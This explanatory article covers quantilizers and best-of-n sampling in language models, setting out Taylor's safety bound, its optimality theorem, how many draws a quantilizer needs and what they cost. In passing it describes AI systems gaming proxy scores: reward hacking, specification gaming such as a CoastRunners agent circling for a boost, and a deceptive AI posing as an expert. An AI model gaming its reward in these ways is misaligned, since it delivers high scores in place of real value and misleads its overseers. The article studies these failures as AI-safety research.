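# The sampling cost of quantilizers and best-of-n sampling in language models

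## What a quantilizer is and what its safety bound says

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that chooses at random among its better options instead of choosing the best one it can find. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it in 2015 in a paper for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI-16 conference. The design needs a trusted source of actions, such as a record of what people do in the same situation, and a score for ranking them. The agent then picks at random from a top fraction of the ranked actions, such as the top tenth or hundredth. Taylor proved a limit on how much more harmful than its trusted source such an agent can be on average, even if nobody has specified what counts as harm. This guarantee requires extra computation, since an agent that can only sample from its source has to discard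 most of what it draws.

Quantilizers are meant to address a problem with maximizers. Theorists often model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer, which uses a utility function to score how good each outcome is and takes the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose job is to make money on the stock market, without regard to whether it causes a crash. Real systems have misbehaved in similar but smaller ways. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several examples. In one, a program that learned the racing game CoastRunners went in a small circle to hit a single boost instead of finishing the race. In another, simulated creatures that evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

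A high score can come from a good action or from one whose score is badly wrong. The harder an agent searches for high scores, the more of these wrongly scored actions it finds. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this effect in tests on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. As the pool of candidates grew, taking the top-scoring one increasingly favoured candidates with overestimated scores.

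### Ten plans and a quantile

The *base distribution* $D$ is the trusted source of actions, and it gives each available action $a$ the probability $D(a)$. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The *proxy score* $U(a)$ is the imperfect measure the agent uses to rank actions. The *hidden cost* $c(a)$ is the harm or loss that the proxy score leaves out, so the true value of an action is $U(a) - c(a)$. The agent has access to $D$ and $U$ but not to $c$. The *quantile* $q$ is the top fraction of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score, from which the quantilizer picks.

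In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a trading assistant has one day to make money and ten possible plans. The base distribution is how often human traders choose each plan, the proxy score is expected profit, and the hidden cost is damage to other people or to the firm, measured in the same unit as profit.

| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Bet on a crash, then set one off | 1% | 100 | 300 |
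| B. Borrow heavily and bet on takeover gossip | 2% | 70 | 10 |
| C. Exploit a price gap between two exchanges | 3% | 60 | 0 |
| D. Bet against a weak company | 4% | 50 | 5 |
| E. Buy just before an earnings report | 10% | 40 | 2 |
| F. Follow a published forecast | 10% | 30 | 0 |
| G. Sell options on existing shares | 15% | 20 | 0 |
| H. Rebalance the portfolio | 15% | 12 | 0 |
| I. Follow yesterday's trend | 20% | 8 | 2 |
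| J. Leave the money on deposit | 20% | 2 | 0 |

If we weight each row by its probability, the human traders average a proxy score of 20 and a hidden cost of 4. Plan A accounts for 3 of those 4 units.

A 0.1-quantilizer goes down the table until it has collected 10% of the probability, which takes it through plans A to D. It discards the rest and scales the four survivors up tenfold, so it picks A with probability 10%, B with 20%, C with 30% and D with 40%. The choice is random, but it keeps the proportions of the base distribution: D remains four times as likely as A. In symbols, with $M_q$ for the score at which the top fraction $q$ begins,

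$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } U(a) > M_q \\ 0 & \text{if } U(a) < M_q \end{cases}$$

and any actions that sit exactly at $M_q$ share whatever probability is left over. Taylor's own definition orders tied actions arbitrarily; a closed form in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) avoids this by splitting the remainder in proportion to base probability.

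Two more quantities describe how far a selecting method departs from its base distribution. The *density ratio* of an action is how many times likelier that action is under the method than under the base distribution. For the 0.1-quantilizer it is 10 for each of plans A to D and 0 for the others. The largest density ratio that a method can produce is its *risk multiplier*, because no harmful action can become more frequent by a greater factor than that. The *KL divergence* is an average instead of a maximum: it is the mean of the logarithm of the density ratio over the method's own choices,

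$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,D) = \sum_a Q(a)\,\ln\frac{Q(a)}{D(a)},$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Here every plan that the quantilizer can pick has the same ratio, so the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats. An agent that always picks A has a density ratio of 100 there and a divergence of $\ln 100$, about 4.61 nats.

### The bound

The safety bound takes two lines. A quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times likelier than it was, so $Q_q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every $a$. If no hidden cost is negative, one can multiply both sides by $c(a)$ and add up over all actions:

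$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

So the expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. In the trading case the bound is $10 \times 4 = 40$. The actual expected hidden cost is $0.1\times300 + 0.2\times10 + 0.4\times5 = 34$, a little lower because a small part of the human traders' hidden cost comes from plans E and I, which the quantilizer never picks. If plan A had a hidden cost of 400 and every other plan had none, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost would be exactly 40.

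The argument works even if no one knows which actions are bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if no one can say whether a particular apple is good. The same reasoning bounds the probability of a bad event, since the hidden cost can be set to 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. MIRI raises an old worry that an agent settling for "good enough" might do its job by building a maximizer. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of doing this, a 0.1-quantilizer's action has at most a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance.

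The bound is relative, though. It limits a quantilizer's expected harm to a multiple of the base distribution's, such as ten times, but doesn't establish whether the base distribution's harm is small enough for that to be acceptable. Taylor worried about a case where ordinary human actions have very good or very bad remote consequences that roughly cancel. The base distribution's average hidden harm is then already high, and a quantilizer might keep most of that harm while losing the benefits that offset it.

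When the quantile $q$ is 1, the agent discards no actions and imitates its base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer, but only over actions that the base distribution could have produced.

| Quantile $q$ | Average proxy score | Average hidden cost | Bound on hidden cost ($4/q$) | Score minus bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 20 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 33.6 | 7.2 | 8 | 25.6 |
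| 0.2 | 51 | 18 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 62 | 34 | 40 | 22 |
| 0.01 (always plan A) | 100 | 300 | 400 | −300 |

Lowering $q$ below $0.01$ doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because plan A already has all the probability, but the bound keeps growing past any cost the agent could incur.

### Why no other rule does better

Many rules would keep an agent near its base distribution. The argument for using a quantilizer instead of another such rule depends on an optimality theorem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* calls that theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because modern training methods already keep a model close to a starting point.

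Suppose a designer knows only that hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is at most $k$. Let $S$ be any rule for choosing actions. The worst hidden cost consistent with that knowledge puts everything on the single action whose density ratio is largest, and so

$$\max_{c \,\ge\, 0,\;\; \mathbb{E}_D[c] \,\le\, k} \mathbb{E}_S[c] \;=\; k \cdot \max_a \frac{S(a)}{D(a)}.$$

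Keeping the worst case down to $k/q$ therefore means the same thing as keeping every density ratio down to $1/q$. Given that cap, the way to get the highest expected proxy score is to fill the best action up to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. That procedure is the quantilizer. The theorem says that for every rule $S$ with a worst-case expected cost of at most $k/q$,

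$$\mathbb{E}_S[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U].$$

If a rule gives any probability to an action outside the base distribution, its expected harm has no worst-case limit, because the designer knows of no limit on the harm that action could do.

Another commenter under the same post asks why the agent should randomize when it could always take the action at the 95th percentile. In the trading case that is plan C, with a score of 60 and no hidden cost, which looks far better than the quantilizer's score of 62 and hidden cost of 34. But this comparison requires knowing the hidden costs. Always choosing C has a density ratio of 33, so if the average cost of 4 had come entirely from C, the agent's hidden cost would be about 133. In his 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey points out that agents that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy score and an action's likelihood under the base distribution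 have the same weakness, because they too tend to settle on one fixed action.

The other proposal is to keep the randomness but cut off the top, where the strangest actions presumably are. Dropping plan A and making up the missing 1% from plan E lowers the actual hidden cost from 34 to 4.2. But it also lowers the average score from 62 to 56 and leaves the worst case at 40, since the remaining plans still have density ratios of 10. On the theorem's assumptions, this is a pure loss. Those assumptions treat a unit of average hidden cost as equally likely to be anywhere, but a designer may have good reason to think that the top-scoring actions are the suspicious ones. An answer to the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* makes this point. If the proxy score gets worse faster towards the extremes than Taylor's assumption allows for, cutting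 off the top can be optimal. The quantilizer is the best rule for someone who knows almost nothing about the hidden cost, but it may not be for someone who knows more.

### The proxy score as an estimate

In January 2016 Taylor gave a second reading of the same mathematics, this time as a response to Goodhart's law. The law holds that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes for the measure. Let $V(a)$ be the true value of an action, and treat the proxy score as an estimate of it that is accurate on average over the base distribution:

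$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[\,|U(a) - V(a)|\,\big] \le k.$$

This allows very large errors on rare actions. With $k = 4$, the score of plan A could be too high by 400, because plan A has a probability of only 1%. A maximizer chooses such an action if the action's score is high enough.

A quantilizer also guarantees the highest expected true value, whatever the errors turn out to be. In the worst case all of the error is overestimation, because an underestimate would use up part of the allowance $k$ and leave the agent better off than it expected. $U - V$ then takes the place of the hidden cost, and the guaranteed true value is $\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - k/q$. The last column of the table above gives this figure for the trading case. It is highest at $q = 0.2$, where the guarantee is 31, compared with 16 for imitation. In Taylor's version the agent may also do nothing, for a value of zero, and it does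 so whenever no quantilizer guarantees more than zero.

The second reading needs a slightly different assumption from the first. The score can overestimate or underestimate value, as long as the average size of the errors is small. Carey shows that the quantilizer's advantage disappears without such a limit on how far the score can underestimate value.

### What counts as one action

The bound covers a single choice, and the factors multiply when an agent makes several. In the toy case, a human trader picks plan A on both of two given days with a probability of one in ten thousand. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each day does so with a probability of one in a hundred, a hundredfold increase instead of a tenfold one. The total expected harm still stays within ten times the human total if the harm simply adds up day by day, but the protection is much weaker if the harm comes from the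 combination of choices.

In Taylor's example of the second kind, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice equal probability. Another computer happens to record each decision as a bit and, after a million bits, runs the file as a program. An agent whose trades encode a dangerous program has only doubled the probability of each decision, but it has multiplied the probability of the whole sequence by $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. An agent can recover the original bound by quantilizing over complete sequences, treating each as one action.

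### Draws and scores from a language model

The example with ten plans assumes that a base distribution is available. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and for text, a language model is an obvious candidate. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. Running it once produces one complete response at random, which is one *draw* from the base distribution. Papers on language models call this distribution the reference policy. The scores come from a reward model, typically a second network trained on comparisons between pairs of responses to score the quality of a response numerically.

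*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the setting in these terms and adds that picking the highest-scoring response is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical samples from the language model. This is nearly the same as the premise of Taylor's second reading. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a concrete example of a reference policy and a proxy reward. The reference policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, fine-tuned on the AlpacaFarm dataset without further alignment training. The proxy reward models learn from preference labels produced by a fixed "gold" reward model, AlpacaRM. Because the gold model stands in for true value, the experimenters can measure the gap between proxy and truth, which can't be observed in ordinary use.

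LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than "a practical buildable design". The first commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* is less pessimistic and sketches how one could be built today. The builder starts with a language model that seems safe, draws many responses and scores them to estimate where the top fraction $q$ begins, then keeps drawing until a response scores above that threshold. This procedure avoids listing all possible responses, which would be infeasible. But with $q = 0.1$, it has to generate and score about ten complete responses for each one it returns, in addition to those used to estimate the threshold.

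## How many draws a quantilizer needs

If the builder already knows the threshold $M_q$, they can draw until a response scores above it. Each draw passes with probability $q$, so this takes $1/q$ draws on average.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling, a method John von Neumann described in 1951. It turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by accepting each draw with a probability equal to its density ratio divided by the largest density ratio. *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) explains that the number of draws up to the first acceptance follows a geometric distribution whose mean is that largest ratio. For a quantilizer, the largest ratio is $1/q$, and every response above the threshold has it, so the sampler accepts every response above the threshold and none below it. Only a response exactly on the threshold is accepted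 at random. For example, a 0.05-quantilizer over the trading plans accepts every draw of A or B but accepts a draw of C with probability 2/3.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers on language models use the term "rejection sampling" for best-of-n sampling, which is a different procedure.

The number of draws varies widely around its average. With $q = 0.01$, the mean is 100 draws, and half the time a passing response turns up within 69. The chance that $n$ draws all fail is $0.99^n$, which doesn't fall below 1% until $n = 459$. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that the number of draws needed to get an acceptance with probability $1-\delta$ is the largest density ratio times $\ln(1/\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to 461 draws, nearly the same figure.

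A builder who can't wait indefinitely may set a limit of $n$ draws. The version of rejection sampling in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) returns the first response when none of the $n$ passes, which amounts to falling back on the base distribution. For a quantilizer this fallback costs performance but not safety. It lowers the risk multiplier from $1/q$ to

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.01$ and a limit of 100 draws, the agent settles for a response below the threshold 37% of the time, and its risk multiplier is 63 instead of 100. If it stops as soon as a response passes, it also makes 63 draws on average, because the same formula gives both numbers.

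### A lower limit on the number of draws

A method that only returns one of its own draws still needs at least 100 draws to reach the top 1%, even if it can return an earlier response or look at the scores so far before deciding whether to continue.

Let $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ be independent draws from the base distribution $D$, and let $K$ be the number that the method makes before it stops. The method may stop on any grounds, provided that it doesn't look at draws it has yet to make. Let $S$ be any set of responses. If the method returns something from $S$, at least one of its $K$ draws must have landed in $S$, so the probability of returning something from $S$ is at most the average number of draws that land there:

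$$\Pr(\text{output} \in S) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[X_i \in S]\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[K]\cdot D(S).$$

The equality is Wald's identity. The average of a sum with a random number of terms equals the average number of terms times the average value of a term, even when the decision to stop adding terms depends on those already seen.

Now let $S$ be the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, so that $D(S) = q$. A method that always returns something from $S$ has a probability of 1 on the left, and so

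$$\mathbb{E}[K] \ge \frac{1}{q}.$$

Rejection sampling with a known threshold meets this limit exactly. Allowing occasional failures saves few draws, because a method that reaches the top 1% nine times in ten still needs at least 90 on average.

Dividing the inequality by $D(S)$ also shows that no set of responses can become more than $\mathbb{E}[K]$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so *the risk multiplier is at most the average number of draws*. A service that never makes more than 64 draws per answer can't make any harmful answer more than 64 times as likely, even if an attacker wrote its reward model. However, a method can make many draws and still have a small risk multiplier. For example, a method that makes a thousand draws and returns the first has a risk multiplier of 1.

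The same inequality appears in research on data compression. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, study how a sender can help a receiver produce a random sample from a chosen distribution while transmitting as few bits as possible. They prove that the expected number of samples examined is at least the largest density ratio, both for methods that return the last sample and for ones that may go back to an earlier sample. They also cite a result of Agustsson and Theis that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the running time of a "general-purpose" algorithm for this task must grow at least as fast as the exponential of the KL divergence. For a quantilizer that exponential is again $1/q$, which suggests that a faster method would have to use some specific property of the base distribution. The inequality does not cover methods that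 use the partial outputs and probabilities available while a language model generates text.

Counting draws is a common way to measure how much work sampling takes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) count sampled responses and likelihood evaluations in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, which analyses how a model can improve by grading its own outputs. Their lower bounds also depend on how much probability the base model gives to high-quality responses. They note that language models are often better at checking whether a response is correct than at producing a correct one, which is a reason to do the extra sampling.

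### When the threshold is unknown

So far we have assumed that the threshold is known. In practice it differs from prompt to prompt, because a reward model's scores depend on the question as well as the answer. Suppose scores on one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the top 1% begins at 2.33. On a harder prompt the mean is $-1$ with the same standard deviation. If the builder uses 2.33 for both, only about one response in 2,300 passes on the harder prompt. The agent then needs 2,300 draws on average instead of 100, and its risk multiplier also rises to 2,300. A single score threshold therefore gives the weakest protection on the prompts where good answers are rarest.

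The builder can instead estimate the threshold for each prompt from a batch of pilot draws. Of $N$ draws, the number that land in the true top fraction $q$ has mean $Nq$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Nq(1-q)}$. Its relative error is the second divided by the first, and setting that equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$N = \frac{1-q}{q\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $q = 0.01$ and a relative standard error of 10%, this comes to 9,900 draws, about a hundred times as many as the quantilizer needs once it has the threshold. Getting within 10% in 95 pilots out of 100 takes about 38,000 draws.

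A threshold set from a small pilot can be far too high. Suppose the builder makes 100 draws, takes the highest score as the threshold and then draws until something beats it. Half of all such pilots lead to a reasonable wait, but a few contain scores so extreme that the average number of further draws across all pilots is infinite, assuming that scores never tie. The average risk multiplier is infinite too, because the agent accepts only outputs that beat the threshold, however rare they are. Setting the threshold at the $k$-th highest of $N$ pilot scores brings both averages down to $N/(k-1)$. With the tenth highest of 1,000, that is 111, close to the intended 100.

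After 9,900 pilot draws, a builder already has 99 responses in the top 1% of the batch, so there is little reason to draw again. It is simpler to make $N$ draws, rank them and return one of the top $k$ at random. Best-of-n sampling is the case $k = 1$.

This scheme needs no threshold, and its safety bound is exact for any size of batch. The total hidden cost of the $k$ finalists can't exceed the total hidden cost of all $N$ draws, which averages $N\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$. A random finalist has on average one $k$-th of the finalists' total, so

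$$\mathbb{E}[c(\text{output})] \;\le\; \frac{N}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

To see that the risk multiplier is $N/k$ and not something smaller, take a rare response $a$ and let $u$ be the fraction of the base distribution that scores higher. Each of the $N$ draws is $a$ with probability $D(a)$. That draw becomes a finalist if fewer than $k$ of the other $N-1$ draws beat it, and then it has one chance in $k$ of selection. Its density ratio is therefore

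$$\frac{N}{k}\,\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(N-1,\,u) \le k-1\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(N-1,u)$ is the number of successes in $N-1$ trials that each succeed with probability $u$. For a response that nothing can beat, $u$ is 0, the probability is 1 and the ratio is exactly $N/k$. (If one response has a sizeable share of the base distribution, as plan A does, repeated draws of it crowd each other out and the ratio falls slightly short.)

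A true quantilizer treats everything above its threshold equally and returns nothing from below it, but this scheme only approximates that cut-off. Picking among the top 10 of 1,000 draws returns something from outside the true top 1% about 12% of the time, and picking among the top 100 of 10,000 does so about 4% of the time. The risk multiplier is 100 in both cases, so the extra 9,000 draws make the cut-off sharper but add no safety. A larger batch can also provide more answers. If an application can use ten different responses to the same prompt, it can return all ten finalists from a batch of 1,000, at 100 draws each. The expected total hidden cost of the ten is then at most 1,000 times the average under the base distribution, the same bound as for ten separate runs of a 0.01-quantilizer.

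### What the draws buy

Selection can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the fraction of responses that the agent can return. A quantilizer therefore applies $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of selection and needs $1/q$ draws, so each additional bit doubles the number of draws.

How much better the responses get depends on how the scores are spread. If they follow a normal distribution, the average score in the top fraction $q$ lies

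$$\frac{\varphi(z_q)}{q}$$

standard deviations above the mean, where $z_q$ is the threshold in standard deviations and $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve at that point. The top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.01% averages 3.96, so the second hundredfold increase in draws adds less than half of what the first one did.

Suppose that a provider charges \$10 per million output tokens, the word fragments that language models generate. A 1,000-token answer then costs one cent to draw. The \$10 price is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, and the costs scale in proportion to it. The table excludes the costs of the prompt and the scoring, which add to every figure.

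| Quantile $q$ | Average draws | Bits of selection | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Cost per answer, threshold known | Cost of estimating the threshold to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.67 | \$1 | \$99 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.96 | \$100 | about \$10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.95 | \$10,000 | about \$1 million |

In the last row, the agent generates a billion tokens to return a thousand. It could also multiply hidden harm by up to a million, so anyone using that setting has to trust the base distribution a great deal.

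The normal curve may be the wrong model for some tasks. If the score is whether a proof passes a checker, and the base distribution produces a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds only 1% of the time, while a 0.0001-quantilizer always succeeds. The second hundredfold increase in draws raises the success rate a hundredfold, and returns don't diminish until success is certain. Using many draws makes most sense on tasks like this, where an answer is either right or useless and checking it takes little compute.

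Delay depends on how many draws run at the same time, as well as on the total computation. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, one 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds. Generated one after another, a hundred answers take 33 minutes, ten thousand take more than two days and a million take 231 days. The draws are independent, so they can also run in parallel, and with enough hardware a batch of any size takes not much longer than a single answer.

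Running draws in parallel takes more draws on average than running them one at a time, because the agent can't stop as soon as one passes. With $q = 0.01$, if the agent draws batches of 100 until one contains a passing response, it makes 158 draws on average, in about 1.6 rounds. Batches of 459 nearly always succeed the first time, but they raise the average to 464 draws. When several responses in a batch pass, the agent has to choose among them at random. If it takes the highest-scoring one, it is no longer a quantilizer and the bound of $1/q$ no longer applies.

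### Whether the cost is competitive

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn argues that filtering many draws from a model is likely to be uncompetitive with using bigger models and training them for longer. He imagines a model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would carry out some task. Returning a single draw is about as safe and as useful as asking a random good person, so it probably won't solve quantum chemistry. Filtering many draws does better, but it takes a lot of compute to get only a few bits of selection.

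He also thinks that the additional power and the additional danger have the same source. As $q$ falls, the agent reaches text that its base distribution would rarely produce. That text might be the work of a brilliant biologist on her best day or of a deceptive AI posing as one. His procedure returns the best of many draws, which is the case $k = 1$ and not strictly a quantilizer, but a quantilizer needs a number of draws of the same order, so his argument about how much sampling is needed still applies.

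Jermyn's arithmetic is hard to dispute, at least for tasks where scores are roughly normal. The comparison with bigger models is less straightforward, because a developer pays for training once but for draws with every answer. At the prices above, a service that gives a billion answers pays \$10 million for single draws and \$1 billion for a 0.01-quantilizer with known thresholds. The difference would pay for a lot of training. Someone who needs two hundred important answers pays only \$198 extra for the quantilizer. A bigger model is also a new base distribution, and somebody has to establish its harm rate. If that model proves trustworthy, a developer can quantilize it too.

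Commenters on the post mostly dispute what quantilizers are for. One argues that they are meant to be safer than agents that aren't generative models, not to make generative models safer, and only in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. This commenter considers the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety fairly unimportant compared with the risk that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. The commenter agrees that the performance penalty matters, but suggests that training a student model on the filtered responses could avoid it.

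Another reply concerns a model whose training data include a reward for each example. With "reward in the top 5%" in its prompt, such a model can produce a suitable response in a single draw. Jermyn was considering models trained on internet text, which mostly lacks such labels. Both suggestions avoid the $1/q$ limit because they no longer return draws from the base distribution, but this also removes the ceiling that the number of draws placed on the risk multiplier. Whether a student or a reward-conditioned model stays within a factor of $1/q$ then depends on how accurately it has learned.

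### A quantilizer as an optimizer with few bits of output

The measure in bits also supports a different objection. A critic argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is effectively a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. The critic counted quantilizers as a failure because AI safety researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output, and had mostly found the idea unsatisfying.

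A quantilizer can match an optimizer that picks the best strategy it can describe in $n$ bits, provided the base distribution gives every such strategy a probability of at least $2^{-(n+c)}$ for some modest constant $c$. With $q = 2^{-(n+c)}$, the quantilizer returns something at least as good as the optimizer's pick. Conversely, in a fixed pseudo-random sequence of draws from the base distribution, roughly the first $2^n$ draws include one from the top $2^{-n}$. An optimizer can specify that draw by its position, which takes about $n$ bits.

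Data compression uses the same technique. The sender and receiver share a seed for a random number generator, which gives them what *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) describes as a practically infinite supply of common random numbers. The sender then transmits only the position of the accepted sample. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the position of the first passing draw carries 8.1 bits of information on average, compared with 6.6 bits of selection. The gap of 1.4 bits barely changes as $q$ falls. Goc and Flamich prove that no method of this type can get below 6.6 bits.

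The equivalence holds for how high a score each agent can reach, but whether it is alarming depends on the base distribution. The critic's first direction needs a distribution over strategies in general, in which any plan that takes $n$ bits to describe turns up about once in $2^n$ tries, and such a distribution is not a trusted source. A reply describes people who steer a coffee-making robot by joystick and succeed about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their actions does better than they do, and it is equivalent to an imitator of the human operators for which a superintelligence supplies two bits of random seed.

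Those two bits restrict the superintelligence much more than two bits of free choice would, because it can only choose among four actions that a human operator might have taken. If the four draws are random and it can't influence them, the probability that any of them falls in a harmful set $S$ is at most $4\,D(S)$. With $n$ bits, the bound is $2^n D(S)$. These bounds hold whatever the superintelligence's goal is, even if it knows exactly which actions are harmful and tries to pick one.

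## How best-of-n sampling compares with a quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ draws, has the same worst-case bound on hidden cost as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. It takes exactly $n$ draws, and the builder doesn't need to know a score threshold, but its outputs rank lower on average than that quantilizer's.

### The distribution of the best draw

Let $u$ now be the *rank* of a response, meaning the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. If scores never tie, the rank of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has a rank of at most $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the best draw's rank,

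$$n\,u^{n-1}.$$

A single draw has a density of 1 at every rank, so this is also the density ratio. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, derive the same expression from the maximum of $n$ uniform random numbers. With $n = 100$, a response at the top rank is 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. The factor is 37 at rank 0.99 and 13.5 at rank 0.98. Below a rank of about 0.955, responses are less likely than under the base distribution.

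The largest value of the ratio is $n$, so the expected hidden cost is at most $n$ times that of the base distribution.

Best-of-n also adjusts to each prompt, because it compares draws only with other draws for the same prompt. In the earlier example, a fixed score threshold that suited one prompt gave a risk multiplier of 2,300 on a harder one. Best-of-100 has a multiplier of at most 100 on both prompts.

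The multipliers compound if someone applies the method twice. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that best-of-$N$ sampling from a best-of-$N$ distribution is the same as best-of-$N^2$ sampling from the original. If a service already returns the best of 10 draws, a customer who takes the best of 10 of its answers gets a multiplier of 100. Quantilizers compound too, since the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth.

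In the example of the ten trading plans, best-of-10 returns plan A, the engineered crash, 9.6% of the time, while the 0.1-quantilizer returns it 10% of the time. Best-of-10 has an average proxy score of 55.2 and an average hidden cost of 31.8, compared with 62 and 34 for the quantilizer. Most of the difference comes from plans E and F. Best-of-10 returns one of these two plans 32% of the time, and the quantilizer never does.

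### What best-of-n gives up at the same risk multiplier

Taylor's optimality theorem implies that best-of-n can't achieve a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer with the same risk multiplier. The 0.01-quantilizer makes every output in the top 1% 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, while best-of-100 reaches that factor only at the very top.

Best-of-100 returns an output from below the true top 1% whenever all 100 draws miss it, which happens with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Its average rank is $100/101$, or 0.990, compared with 0.995 for the 0.01-quantilizer. Picking at random among the top 10 of 1,000 draws has the same risk multiplier and an average rank of 0.9945. The average rank is also the *win rate*, the probability that an output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base distribution, so best-of-100's win rate is about half a percentage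 point lower than the quantilizer's.

Ranks don't show how much better one response is than another. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) gives a formula for the average score of the best of $n$ draws. The formula weights the score at each rank $u$ by $n\,u^{n-1}$ and integrates over $u$. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the 0.01-quantilizer.

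The loss can be larger when answers either pass or fail. If 1% of draws pass, the 0.01-quantilizer always succeeds, but best-of-100 succeeds only 63% of the time. The gap is smaller at any other pass rate. If one draw in 10,000 passes, the quantilizer succeeds 1% of the time and best-of-100 0.995%, and if 5% pass, the rates are 100% and 99.4%. For other kinds of score, the average depends on the chances of clearing each score level, and the same comparison applies at each level. Best-of-n therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of what the $1/n$-quantilizer achieves, measured from the lowest possible score. In the trading case it achieves 89%.

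### A comparison at equal average rank

A builder can also fix the quality of the output, rather than the risk multiplier, and ask which method departs less from the base distribution. A quantilizer's output has an average rank of $1 - q/2$, compared with $n/(n+1)$ for best-of-n. These are equal when $q = 2/(n+1)$, which for $n = 100$ is $2/101$, just under 2%. The table assumes that responses never repeat or tie.

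| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer with $q = 2/101$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Risk multiplier | 100 | 50.5 |
| KL divergence | 3.62 nats | 3.92 nats |
| Number of draws | exactly 100 | 50.5 on average, if the threshold is known |
| Chance of an output from the top 0.1% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Chance of an output from the top 1% | 63% | 50.5% |
| Chance of an output from below the quantilizer's threshold | 13.5% | 0 |
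| Average score, if scores are normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 2.51 | 2.42 |

The quantilizer has half the risk multiplier of best-of-100 because its density ratio is flat. It makes every response above its threshold 50.5 times as likely as under the base distribution. Best-of-100 exceeds this ratio in the top 0.7% of the base distribution, which supplies half of its outputs. If all the hidden cost is in the top 0.1%, best-of-100 multiplies it by 95 and the quantilizer by 50.5.

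Best-of-100 has a lower KL divergence than the quantilizer because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over all outputs. Every output of the quantilizer has a ratio of 50.5. Best-of-100 sometimes returns a response with a ratio near 100, but it also returns some from below the quantilizer's threshold, where the ratio is less than 14, and the geometric mean of its ratios is 37. For large $n$ and equal average rank, the quantilizer's divergence is about 0.31 nats higher than that of best-of-$n$, and its risk multiplier is about half as large.

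Best-of-n has close to the highest win rate that any policy can reach for a given KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares it with the optimal policy. The gap in win rate is less than one percentage point and is largest at $n = 2$.

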